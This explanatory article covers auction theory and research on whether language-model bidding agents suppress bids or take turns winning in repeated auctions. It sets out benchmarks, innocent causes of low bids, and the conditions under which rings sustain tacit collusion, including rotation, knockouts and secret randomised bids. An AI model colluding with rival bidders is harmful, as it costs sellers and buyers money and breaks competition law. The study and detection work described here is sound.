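# Bid suppression and bid rotation by language-model agents in repeated auctions

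## Repeated auctions, bid rigging and language-model bidders

In an auction, competing bids set the price of something for sale, or of a job that a buyer wants done. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) that auctions set the daily price of electricity, allocate rights to radio frequencies and often determine which company collects a town's rubbish. In many of these auctions, the same companies bid against each other repeatedly.

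Bidders who meet repeatedly may compete less. In bid suppression, they keep their bids below the level that competition would produce. In bid rotation, they take turns winning, and the others hold back. Both practices reduce the auctioneer's revenue, and competition authorities prosecute companies that agree to them. Since 2024, economists have been testing whether similar behavior arises, with or without an agreement, when a company lets a language model choose its bids. A language model is a program, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that takes written instructions and produces written answers.

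### Three auction formats

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose a website sells an advertising slot that is worth $90 to firm A, $60 to firm B and $30 to firm C, and the firms bid $60, $40 and $20. Firm A wins, pays $60 and makes a profit of $30. All three firms bid less than the slot was worth to them, which economists call bid shading. This is not suspicious, since a winner that bids its full value makes no profit. A lower bid brings more profit if it wins but wins less often, and a competitive bidder tries to choose the bid that best balances the two.

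In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Here the three firms do best to bid their true values of $90, $60 and $30, so firm A wins and pays $60. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) explains why bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. If firm A had bid $70, it would still have won and paid $60. If it had bid $50, it would have lost the slot to firm B and missed a $30 profit. Bidding too high does not help either. Firm B could have won by bidding $100, but it would then have paid $90 for a slot worth $60 to it.

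The seller receives $60 in both cases. The match is exact because the example uses simple numbers, but it reflects a more general result. In the early 1960s the economist William Vickrey showed that the best-known auction formats bring in the same revenue on average, provided that bidders are rational and risk-neutral and their values are independent of one another.

In a procurement auction, also called a reverse auction, the auctioneer is the buyer. Suppliers each quote a price, and the lowest quote wins and is the price the buyer pays. Subtracting each value and bid in the first example from $100 turns that first-price auction into a procurement auction, such as one for cleaning an office. The values of $90, $60 and $30 become three firms' costs of $10, $40 and $70, and the bids of $60, $40 and $20 become quotes of $40, $60 and $80. The firm with the lowest cost wins at $40 and again makes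 a profit of $30. Shading a bid below value becomes marking up a quote above cost. Klemperer sees "no formal distinction" between the two kinds of auction. However, weaker competition harms the seller in a sale by lowering the price, while in procurement it harms the buyer by raising the price.

In all these examples each firm knows exactly what winning is worth to it, but often no bidder knows this. Companies bidding for a gas field have to guess how much gas there is, and the company with the most optimistic guess tends to win and overpay. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 economics prize for work on auctions, showed that sensible bidders allow for this "winner's curse" by bidding below their best estimate, and further below it the less certain they are. Low bids can therefore have an innocent cause unrelated to profit margins or rivals.

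### What repetition adds

A bidder in a one-time auction has only that auction's profit to consider, but in a repeated auction each bidder learns something about the previous round and can react to it. The auctioneer determines how much bidders learn. For example, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that when Google moved its advertising auctions to the first-price format, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

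Suppose two firms each value a weekly advertising slot at $10. In a single auction, each has a reason to outbid the other until almost no profit is left. Now suppose both bid $4 last week. A firm that bids $5 this week is certain to win the slot, but its rival will notice and may bid $9 for the next two weeks. The firm has to weigh one week of higher profit against several weeks of lower profit, and it may decide to stay at $4 without communicating with anyone.

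Repetition also helps bidders who explicitly conspire. According to the OECD's (2025) guidelines on bid rigging in public purchasing, a run of similar tenders gives the members of a group enough contracts to share. It also lets them punish a member who cheats by competing for the contracts they had set aside for it. Steady, predictable demand makes sharing easier because every member can expect a turn.

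### Four forms of bid rigging

Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders about who will win. Economists call the group that makes it a bidding ring. The OECD guidelines and the US Department of Justice's *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, a primer for people who run tenders, describe the same four classic forms:

- In agreed abstention, a company that would otherwise have bid stays out, or withdraws a bid it has already made, so that the chosen company wins. Sometimes every bidder stays away, in the hope that the buyer will change the terms or give one of them the contract without a tender.
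- A cover bid is a bid meant to lose, either because the price is too high or because it comes with terms that the buyer will not accept. Its purpose is to make the auction look contested.
- In bid rotation, the members of the ring all keep bidding but take turns at being the winner. The turns may give each company contracts of about equal value, or larger companies may get more.
- In market division, companies split up customers, regions or types of contract among themselves. Each then stays out of the others' territory, or puts in only cover bids there.

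Rings often combine these schemes. In a rotation, for instance, the companies not due to win must lose convincingly, which they can do by submitting cover bids. The winner may also compensate the losers with cash or subcontracts.

Rigged auctions are hard to spot one at a time because a rigged tender can have flawless paperwork. Halvorson (2026), in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement*, puts US federal contract spending at about $793 billion in fiscal year 2025 and argues that officials mostly check it for compliance, purchase by purchase. Signs of collusion appear only when somebody compares many purchases over several years. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation analyzed bid data in this way and found signs of cover bidding in at least a third of the highway contracts examined.

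Even a striking pattern does not prove bid rigging. The US Department of Justice says in a primer that a strict rotation "defies the law of chance", but that such signs only justify an investigation. A company may lawfully submit a hopelessly high bid because it is too busy for the job and wants to stay on the buyer's list. Winners can also change without collusion. If two firms both bid $10 for the weekly slot every time and a coin toss settles the tie, each will win about half the auctions, though neither is holding back for the other. It therefore helps to call the bare pattern of changing winners "alternation" and to keep "rotation" for a scheme in which bidders take turns.

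All four forms rest on an agreement, and when bidders reach it through messages, the result is explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, profits stay above the competitive level without any communication, because each bidder expects its rivals to react. The two firms that stay at $4 are colluding tacitly, because they have made no agreement and each expects the other to retaliate.

### Two meanings of "bid suppression"

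Antitrust officials and researchers on bidding algorithms use the term "bid suppression" differently. In OECD and US Department of Justice manuals, it means an agreement among competitors that some of them will not bid or will withdraw their bids. In research on bidding algorithms, it refers to bids that are submitted but low. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023), which simulates auctions with several kinds of bidding software, uses the term for "the observed revenue gap without presupposing its cause".

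From here on, bid suppression means bidding below the competitive benchmark, which is the bid that theory predicts for an auction held only once. In a procurement auction, it means asking prices above that benchmark.

The definition deliberately omits the cause. Rawat points out that three different programs can cost the seller the same amount: one that has tried too few bids to find the good ones, one that is making a limited budget last, and one that has learned to punish rivals for bidding high. If a slot worth $10 to both bidders keeps selling for $6, an observer cannot tell from the price alone which kind of program is bidding.

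### Where software already bids

Automated bidding is already the norm in online advertising. Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding* reports that more than 80% of the company's advertisers use it. Most of this software is not a language model. The dominant systems on the big advertising platforms do what Rawat calls pacing, which means adjusting bids so that a fixed budget lasts across many auctions.

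Power companies automate their bids too. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026) found no sustained market power but reported that automation and battery bidding were making companies' conduct more complex to assess. In freight, C.H. Robinson says its AI quoting agent has produced over a million price quotes, each in 32 seconds. Suppliers in a procurement auction also quote a price for a job, but a customer who asks for a quote may not be running an auction.

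Language models are now moving into auction-based advertising. PPC Land's *Advertising platforms merge behind AI agents as infrastructure scramble intensifies* reports that the industry body IAB Tech Lab introduced auction standards for autonomous buying systems in November 2025. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) describes a connection Amazon opened three months later, through which agents built on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can create, change and delete advertising campaigns. The announcement does not describe agents choosing every bid, and the evidence of agents doing that comes from experiments.

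### How a language-model bidder works

Researchers build a language-model bidder by writing a small program that calls the model once per auction. They need the program because each call is a separate computation, and nothing from the previous round carries over unless the program copies it into the new prompt (the text the model receives).

Fish and colleagues used this design with GPT-4 in a first-price auction with two bidders, repeated 300 times. Each round runs as a loop:

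1. The prompt starts with instructions. The model's top priority is to place bids that maximise the user's profit in the long run, and the prompt states what the item is worth to that user.
2. The program adds the history of up to 100 recent auctions: the bidder's own bid, whether it won, what it paid and what it earned. After a loss the history includes the winning bid, and after a win it includes the bid that would have been enough.
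3. The program adds the notes that the model wrote in the previous round. There are two files of them, one for plans and one for insights.
4. The model writes its observations, then new versions of both files, then its bid as a single number.
5. The program compares the two bids, picks the winner at random if they are equal, and records the result for the next round.

Both bidders place the same fixed value on the item throughout a run. They cannot send each other messages, and nothing in the instructions asks them to collude. Each can learn about the other only from the auction results. The same prompt can lead to different bids because the model's answers are partly random, so the researchers repeat the 300-round sequence several times.

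Fish and colleagues found that notes helped GPT-4 in a simpler task, in which it set prices as the only seller in a market. The model settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both the plans and the insights after every round. Erasing just the plans left 11 successful runs, and erasing just the insights left all 12. The task had no rival seller, so it measured competence rather than collusion. But a bidder that cannot carry a plan from one round to the next is probably a poor test of either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also gives its agents, language models acting as buyers and sellers, a lasting memory to which each can add one entry per round.

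Most earlier work on collusion by algorithms used simpler learners, mainly Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. A Q-learning bidder starts with no knowledge of auctions and needs a lot of practice; Rawat ran up to 100,000 simulated auctions per trial. A language model can bid sensibly from the start because its developers have already trained it on huge amounts of text, which removes one of the main practical obstacles to using it. This training also lets the user set the goal in ordinary words, and the wording may affect the bids. Fish and colleagues therefore ran their auctions with two versions of the instructions, one reminding the model that lower bids mean lower payments and the other that higher bids are more likely to win.

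Language models can also bid oddly in one-shot auctions, where there are no later rounds to influence their bids. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in such auctions and compared their bids with theory and with the results of human experiments. In second-price auctions, where bidding below value can only hurt the bidder, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small model Llama-3-8B still mostly bid below value, whereas people tend to bid too much. GPT-5-mini, which does more computation before it answers, bid almost exactly what theory prescribes. A low bid in a repeated auction may therefore be just the model's usual mistake. To rule that out, an experimenter needs to know what the same model bids in a one-shot auction.

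## When a low bid counts as a suppressed bid

A bid counts as low only if it is below what a competitive bidder would have offered in the same auction. That benchmark depends on the number of bidders and what they know about each other's values, so a bid that is suspiciously low in one auction can be above the benchmark in another.

### The benchmark when everyone knows the value

Suppose the two firms that each value an advertising slot at $10 know each other's valuations and bid in only one auction. If both bid $6, a coin toss picks the winner, so each firm makes $4 half the time, or $2 on average. A firm that bids $6.01 instead wins for certain and makes $3.99. Its rival would then do better to bid $6.02, and the same reasoning rules out any winning bid that leaves enough profit to be worth outbidding. One firm also won't bid $10 while the other bids $7, because the higher bidder could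 have won with $7.01.

The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of bids where neither firm can gain by changing its own, is for both to bid $10. When both bidders know the value v, the competitive benchmark is therefore v, and competition leaves them no profit.

### The benchmark when values are private

More often, a bidder knows what the item is worth to itself but not to its rivals. In the standard textbook model, each of n bidders has a value between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and knowing one bidder's value doesn't help predict another's.

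Suppose all the rivals bid the same fraction a of their values. A bid of b beats a particular rival if that rival's value is below b/a, which happens with probability b/a. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (b/a)^(n−1). A bidder with value v that bids b therefore expects a profit of

(v − b) × (b/a)^(n−1)

The best bid is the one at which the derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, and so

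b = (n − 1)/n × v

The result does not depend on the fraction a. If every bidder bids (n − 1)/n of its value, none can do better by changing its bid. Each bidder bids half its value when there are two bidders, two thirds when there are three and nine tenths when there are ten.

A bid of 0.7v counts as suppressed when two bidders both know v, because it is 30% below the benchmark of v. With three bidders who have private values, the benchmark is 0.67v, so the same bid is 5% too high. With a fourth such bidder, the benchmark rises to 0.75v and the bid is again too low.

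A minimum price also raises the benchmark. Bichler, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, give the formula for a minimum price r:

b = (n − 1)/n × v + r^n / (n × v^(n−1))

The extra term most affects bidders whose value is just above the minimum. With three bidders and a minimum of 0.50, a bidder with a value of 0.60 should bid about 0.52.

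Procurement works the same way, except that the lowest price wins. If three suppliers have costs spread evenly between $0 and $100, a supplier with a cost of $40 is in the position of a bidder with a value of $60. That bidder would offer $40, so the supplier quotes $60, which is a competitive price even though it is 50% above cost.

### From bidders' profits to the seller's revenue

An experimenter may report what the bidders earned but not what the seller received. When the item is worth the same amount v to every bidder, one figure gives the other. The winner pays a price p and keeps v − p, the losers get nothing, and the seller receives p. In every auction that ends in a sale,

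revenue = v − the sum of the bidders' profits

The formula also holds for averages over many rounds. If two firms bidding for the $10 slot earn $1.50 and $2.50 per round on average, the seller receives $6 per round, $4 less than the benchmark, regardless of which firm won more often.

With private values, the winner's own value must replace v, and large profits are no longer suspicious in themselves. When two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher value is 2/3 on average. Even without collusion, the winner bids only half its value, so on average the seller receives 1/3 and the winner keeps 1/3.

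### Innocent reasons for missing the benchmark

These benchmarks assume that bidders care only about their average profit, can bid any amount and make no mistakes. Real bidders may differ in all three ways.

A bidder that dislikes risk will accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, so in a first-price auction with private values it bids above the benchmark. For example, a bidder that would accept $25 for certain in place of a coin toss for $100 or nothing can be modeled by replacing profit with its square root in the calculation above. With three such bidders, the best bid rises from 0.67v to 0.8v. People in laboratory auctions tend to bid above the risk-neutral benchmark, as Shah and colleagues note. Risk aversion can therefore hide suppression. If the three bidders agreed to hold their bids down to 0.7v, they would still be bidding above the usual benchmark.

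Coarse price steps can lower bids. Suppose the auction for the $10 slot accepts only whole dollars, and both firms bid $8. Each makes $1 on average. A firm gains nothing by raising its bid to $9, because it would win every time but still make only $1. The price can therefore stay at $8, 20% below the value, even though neither firm is thinking about later rounds. With one-cent steps, the price can stay only two cents below the value for the same reason.

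A bidder's goal also affects how low it bids. An advertiser often gives an agency a fixed budget to spend and does not want money back, so the agency may aim for the highest return on each dollar instead of the highest profit. Bichler and colleagues analyze such bidders, defining return on investment as profit divided by the price paid. If the price of a slot worth $10 falls from $5 to $2, the profit rises from $5 to $8, while the return rises from 100% to 400%. Because a low price improves the return much more than the profit, bidders who maximize return shade their bids more than bidders who maximize profit.

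Bichler and colleagues prove this for a wide class of value distributions, and for evenly spread values they find the exact bids. With two bidders, private values and a minimum price r, the equilibrium bid is

v / (1 + ln(v/r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the minimum is 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, while a profit-maximizing bidder would bid 0.50. The difference shrinks as competition grows. With five bidders, the two bids are 0.75 and 0.80.

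In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is still the best strategy for both kinds of bidder, so only first-price revenue falls. With two return-maximizing bidders and a minimum of 0.05, the formulas give average revenue of about 0.34 in a second-price auction and 0.18 in a first-price auction. With three bidders, the figures are 0.50 and 0.39.

From 2019, large advertising exchanges, including Google's, moved from second-price to first-price auctions, and some exchanges then reported losing revenue. Simulations with Q-learning bidders have made collusion among bidding programs a plausible explanation. But bidders would also pay less if each independently pursued its best return. Bichler and colleagues conclude that lower first-price revenue is not by itself a sign of collusion.

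They also tested whether programs that learn by trial and error would drift below even this lower equilibrium. Three bidders, each trying to maximize its return, took part in 10 million auctions and saw only their own results. Their bids settled close to the one-shot equilibrium with each of three standard learning algorithms. However, the programs were not language models, and the simulated market never changed. The researchers say their results do not mean that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets.

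The simulation used three bidders because, with only two, bids that look like a cartel's can be each bidder's best choice in a single auction. Bids came in steps of 0.05, starting at the minimum of 0.05. On that grid, two bidders who maximize their return both bid the minimum, however much they value the item. If both bid 0.05, a bidder who values the item at 1 earns a return of 1,900% half the time, or 950% on average. Bidding 0.10 instead would win every auction but cut the return to 900%.

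A language-model bidder may bid lower only because its user asked it to maximize return on advertising spending rather than profit.

### What language models bid when there is no next round

Language models also have bidding habits that depend little on the auction's rules. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran one-shot first-price, second-price and third-price auctions in which three bidders had private values between $0 and $49. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder pays only the third-highest bid. Because the winner pays so much less than it bids, the benchmark bid with three bidders is twice the bidder's value. The table gives average bids as a fraction of value.

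| | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The benchmark triples from the first-price to the third-price auction, but GPT-4o's bids barely change. They are 23% above the benchmark in the first-price auction, 12% below it in the second-price and 56% below it in the third-price. The bidders had no later rounds in which to gain from bidding low, so the low bids cannot be tacit collusion.

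GPT-4o wrote a short plan before each bid. Depending on the auction format, 60% to 68% of these plans called for bidding below its value. One plan for a second-price auction begins, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." Bidding below value is sensible in a first-price auction but a mistake in a second-price one. The plans may not show how the model arrived at its bids, but when a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it.

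Such a habit could easily be mistaken for suppression in an auction where everyone knows the value. A model that always bid 82% of its value would be 23% above the benchmark against two rivals with private values, but 18% below it against one rival when both bidders know v.

In first-price auctions with private values, most of the models tested tend to bid too high. Shah and colleagues also used three bidders and the two-thirds benchmark, and they excluded bids within 2% of it. Of the remaining bids, 86% of GPT-4o's, 90% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 98% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too high. The figure for people was 68%, which the researchers reconstructed from published statistics. All of GPT-5-mini's bids were within 2% of the benchmark. Only the small model Llama-3-8B mostly bid too low. So if one of the larger models bid below two thirds of its value in such an auction, its usual bidding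 habits alone would not explain the low bid.

GPT-4o also did not lower its bids enough to avoid the winner's curse when the item was worth the same to everyone but no bidder knew exactly how much. In first-price auctions of this kind, Shah and colleagues found that the winner lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven.

The researchers also had GPT-4o bid in 15 consecutive private-value auctions with feedback. In the first-price version, its bids differed from the benchmark by an average of 25% in both the first five rounds and the last five. This is only weak evidence about collusion, since every bidder got a new value each round and the prompt included a warning not to expect patterns to repeat.

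### How wording and mistakes move bids

Small changes to a prompt can change bids even when the auction rules stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tested this in second-price auctions with the four models in the table. Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price the bidder pays, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, as the models shaded their bids further. If bids fall after an experimenter adds a line about rivals to the prompt, the cause may be confusion rather than strategic restraint.

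Telling the models to be risk-averse also lowered their bids, from an average of $2.67 below value to $4.71 below. Attitudes to risk should not affect bids in a second-price auction. The result suggests that a model told to be cautious may bid to avoid overpaying without accounting for the risk of losing.

More capable models make fewer of these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the second-price benchmark by three cents on average under the standard description. When the researchers described the rival's highest bid as the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the bid for a first-price auction, but the auction was second-price. The new wording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

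Mistakes can also push bids up. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model received a value for the item and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. The task takes only simple arithmetic: multiply the chance of winning by the profit from a win for each bid, then choose the bid with the largest result. The researchers based one set of menus on eBay closing prices for handheld computers, game consoles and watches.

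When the researchers made the models answer after 768 tokens (words or parts of words) of working, wrong answers were skewed towards the highest bid on the menu. For four of the six models, the highest bid accounted for 40% to 48% of wrong answers on the eBay menus, compared with about 18% if the models had chosen a wrong bid at random. Across all six models, mistakes cost bidders 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. Models often passed over an option they had already ranked first in their working, and bad arithmetic was rarely the main cause of the mistakes.

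Much of the loss came from the token limit. With up to 4,096 tokens, the five models that Khaleti and colleagues tested closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without reasoning and using the calculator. The team did not test larger models, and choosing from a menu with known odds is easier than working out a bid from scratch. Still, the results show that a model's errors need not favor the bidder, since here they would have favored the seller.

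### What a claim of suppression must rule out

A low bid can look suppressed because the benchmark is wrong, so the researcher first has to calculate the benchmark for the actual number of bidders, the permitted price steps, any minimum price and the goal in the prompt. The benchmark also depends on what information the bidders have. If two models have the same value but each prompt gives only that model's own, neither has information at the start that its rival will pay as much. Each then has a reason to shade its bid until the results show how strong the competition is.

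A model may also bid low out of habit, whether or not the auction repeats. The best comparison is the same model, with the same values and nearly the same prompt, in an auction it knows will not be repeated. Suppose a model bids $8.20 for the $10 slot in a one-shot auction and $6 after 200 rounds against the same rival. It bids $1.80 below $10 even without repetition, so only the other $2.20 of the shortfall can be a response to repetition. That $2.20 may still come from poor learning rather than fear of retaliation, and telling the two apart requires experiments that deliberately change a rival's bids.

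Outside the laboratory, bidders' values and goals are usually hidden, so an observer who sees only the bids cannot calculate the benchmark.

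## Why low bids and turn-taking can last without an agreement

Fear of a bidding war can keep two firms bidding $4 for a weekly advertising slot that each values at $10. Whether it does depends on how much each firm cares about later auctions, which is measured by the discount factor d. If d is 0.9, a dollar of profit next week is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the week after is worth 81 cents. With interest of 10% a year and no other reason to discount, d would be about 0.998 for a week. But d also reflects the chance that there will be no next auction. If a firm sees a 10% chance each week that the auctions will stop, its d is about 0.9.

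### Sharing a low price

Suppose both firms bid $4 every week and a coin toss settles the tie. The winner makes $6, so each firm makes $3 a week on average. Both expect that if either bids more than $4, they will both bid $10 from then on, and neither will make a profit.

A firm that keeps bidding $4 expects a stream of profits worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A firm that bids $4.01 wins for certain and makes almost $6 this week, but nothing in later weeks. Holding back is therefore at least as profitable if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 6, or d ≥ 1/2, where d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, holding back is worth $30 and cheating $6. If d is 0.4, holding back is worth only $5, so the low price does not last.

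The condition is the same for any shared bid below $10, because a lower price raises the profit from cheating and the profit from holding back in the same proportion. A price of $1 is therefore as sustainable as a price of $9, and the argument doesn't determine which price the firms will settle on. Coarse price steps lower the threshold only slightly, because a firm that cheats has to pay a full step more. For an item worth 1 and bid steps of 0.05, the formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) gives a threshold of 0.49.

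### Taking turns

Now suppose firm A wins in odd weeks and firm B in even weeks. The winner bids $4 and the other firm bids $3.99. Each firm makes $6 every two weeks, the same average as before, but this arrangement requires more patience.

The firm whose turn it is has nothing to gain by changing its bid. The other firm can bid $4.01 and make almost $6 now, or it can wait and make $6 next week, $6 two weeks after that, and so on. Waiting is worth

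6d + 6d³ + 6d⁵ + … = 6d/(1 − d²)

This is at least $6 if d + d² ≥ 1, so d must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The threshold is higher than for a shared price because, as Banchio and Skrzypacz point out, cheating raises a firm's chance of winning from 0 to 1 when it is supposed to lose, but only from 1/2 to 1 when it is supposed to tie.

Fixed turns have an advantage over a lottery. If a public coin toss before each auction chose the winner, the losing firm would have only an even chance of winning next week, so the threshold would rise to 2/3.

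These thresholds assume that every auction is worth the same. Suppose d is 0.8, so that waiting is worth about $13.33, and one week the slot is worth $30 instead of $10. At a price of $4, the firm that is out of turn could make almost $26 by cheating. The other firm would have to bid at least $16.67 that week to remove the temptation. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2024), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, find the same problem in a model of procurement auctions, where a ring may have to accept less profit on its largest contracts. They also find that the ring can partly solve this problem if the designated winner varies its bid at random and keeps it secret, because a cheat then can't be sure of undercutting it. When they fitted the model to the records of a Japanese ring, this secrecy raised expected profits by as much as 56%.

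### More than two bidders

When n firms share a low price, each wins one auction in n, but a firm that cheats still takes the whole profit of one auction. The condition becomes d ≥ (n − 1)/n, or d ≥ 2/3 for three firms.

Under rotation, the firm that won last is the most tempted to bid out of turn, because it has the longest wait. With three firms, it must sit out two auctions before each win. Waiting is worthwhile if d²/(1 − d³) ≥ 1, or d² + d³ ≥ 1, which holds when d is at least about 0.755. For n firms, the condition is dⁿ⁻¹ + dⁿ ≥ 1.

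| Number of bidders | Minimum d, shared low price | Minimum d, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.930 |

Even ten firms need a discount factor of only 0.93, a low requirement if they meet weekly and expect to continue for years. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent them from keeping bids low in frequent auctions. An outsider is a more serious obstacle. If a third firm values the slot at $7 and bids competitively, the other two cannot keep the price much below $7, however patient they are.

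Banchio and Skrzypacz also simulated three Q-learning bidders in a first-price auction. Low bids were harder to sustain than with two bidders when the discount factor was 0.99, but they returned when it was 0.999. Both discount factors are far above 2/3, so the patience condition can't explain the difference. The programs kept no record of past auctions beyond their running estimates of what each bid earns, and they were not designed to punish a rival.

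### The cost of taking turns when values vary

Which firm wins usually affects their combined profit, though not if the slot is always worth $10 to both. Suppose each of two bidders draws a new private value between 0 and 1 for every auction, with all values equally likely, and the seller sets no minimum price.

Under competition, the winner's profit averages 1/3, and each bidder wins half the time, so each averages 1/6 per auction. Under blind rotation, the bidders take turns winning at a price near zero, whatever their values. The winner's value averages 1/2, so each bidder's profit averages about 1/4 per auction. If a ring always let the bidder with the higher value win at a price near zero, the winner's profit would average about 2/3, and each bidder would average about 1/3 per auction.

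| | Profit per bidder | Seller's revenue | Value lost because the wrong bidder wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blind rotation | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Higher value always wins | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Blind rotation costs the seller 1/3 per auction, but the two bidders together gain only 1/6. The other 1/6 is lost because the bidder who values the slot less wins it half the time.

Private values also make rotation harder to sustain. The temptation is greatest for a bidder who values the item at 1 when it is not its turn. If it cheats, it makes almost 1 now and 1/6 per auction afterwards, since competition with private values still leaves some profit. Waiting pays only if

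d/(2(1 − d²)) ≥ 1 + d/(6(1 − d))

which requires a discount factor of about 0.91, compared with 0.618 when both values are known and equal. If both bidders instead bid the minimum every time and let a coin toss decide, the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86.

### Rings with and without side payments

To do better than blind rotation, a ring has to find out which member values the item most. Every member wants to win at a low price, so each has a reason to exaggerate its value. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) shows that the solution depends on whether members can pay each other.

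A weak ring is one whose members cannot pay each other. McAfee and McMillan prove that such a ring can do no better than to have all its members submit identical bids. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014) explain in *Auctions and Bid Rigging* that every member whose value exceeds the minimum price bids exactly that minimum, and the auctioneer picks a winner at random. In the example above, each member makes 1/4 on average, the same as under blind rotation.

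A minimum price greatly reduces what a weak ring can gain. *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) calculates the profits for two bidders with evenly spread values. Joining a weak ring raises a bidder's profit per auction by 0.083 when there is no minimum price, but by only about 0.01 when the minimum is 0.5. For some distributions with a long tail of high values, a weak ring gains nothing over competition, because choosing the winner at random wastes too much value.

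A strong ring can make side payments, so it can first hold its own auction, called a knockout. The winner then bids the minimum price in the real auction and divides the difference between its knockout bid and that price equally among the losers.

Suppose two members have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the seller sets no minimum. In equilibrium, each bids one third of its value in the knockout. If their values are $90 and $60, they bid $30 and $20. The first member buys the item for almost nothing, pays the second $30 and makes a $60 profit. A member that exaggerated its value would win more often but pay more when it won. The item always goes to the member with the higher value, and each member's average profit reaches the full 1/3.

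A strong ring still needs a way to stop a member from ignoring the knockout and bidding for itself. Zhang (2022) studies rings that rely on repetition to do this and finds two thresholds for the discount factor. The ring achieves the best possible outcome if the discount factor is above the higher threshold. It cannot enforce any side payments, or any bid below the second-highest value, if the discount factor is below the lower one.

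### Rotation that depends on past wins

Bidders who can't pay each other in money can pay in future auctions. In Aoyagi's scheme, two bidders report their values before each auction to a coordinator, which then tells them what to bid:

1. In the normal phase, the bidder with the higher reported value bids the minimum price and the other stays out.
2. After each win, the scheme may switch to a phase that favors the loser. The higher the winner's report, the more likely the switch.
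3. The loser then has first claim on the item for a fixed number of auctions, after which the normal phase resumes.

Exaggerating now has a drawback, because the winner may have to give up several later auctions. With evenly spread values and no minimum price, each bidder makes 88.6% of the ideal profit of 1/3, compared with 75% under blind rotation and 50% under competition. A discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain this.

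This scheme is explicit collusion because it uses reports and a coordinator. But Aoyagi also shows that published auction results can replace the reports. In a first-price auction, both bidders can bid just above the minimum, bidding slightly more when their value is higher. If the auctioneer announces the winner and the winning bid, that bid reveals the winner's value, and its size determines how likely the winner is to lose its next few turns. Profits come arbitrarily close to those of the version with reports. The bidders need a public source of randomness to decide when to switch, and both must already know how bids correspond to values.

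Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz (2001), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, study what bidders can achieve without communicating when they learn little from each auction. In the version of the model that Hendricks and colleagues describe, the seller announces only who won. Bidders can earn more than they would from blind rotation if those with more past wins become less likely to win, or even sit out for a while, but they cannot capture the full profit. This limit becomes less severe as the number of bidders grows, so a larger ring has at least this advantage when values are private.

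Other results differ on how close bidders can get to full collusive profit without communicating. In *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*, Rachmilevitch (2013) constructs a scheme for two bidders that beats blind rotation without communication, side payments or a public source of randomness. In *Collusion with (almost) no information*, Hoerner and Jamison (2007) prove that very patient firms can come close to the full profit even if each sees only whether it won. Firms in their model may act on private information about their own past, whereas Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz consider strategies based on the public record.

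In rotation of this kind, the same bidder may win several times in a row when its values are high and then win less often for a while. A record of winners without strict alternation therefore does not rule out rotation.

### Protecting the designated winner

In a first-price auction, the designated winner must bid low to make a profit, and a low bid is easy to beat. In a second-price auction, it can bid high and still pay little. If firm A bids $10 for the slot and firm B bids $0, firm A wins and pays nothing. Firm B could win by bidding $11, but it would pay $10 and make no profit.

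Banchio and Skrzypacz find that, with very fine price steps, rotation in a second-price auction works at any discount factor, so no threat is needed to keep firm B from bidding out of turn. With steps of 0.05, their formulas give a minimum discount factor for rotation of 0.03 in a second-price auction and 0.63 in a first-price auction. When bidders share a low price instead, the minimums are much closer, at 0.51 and 0.49 respectively.

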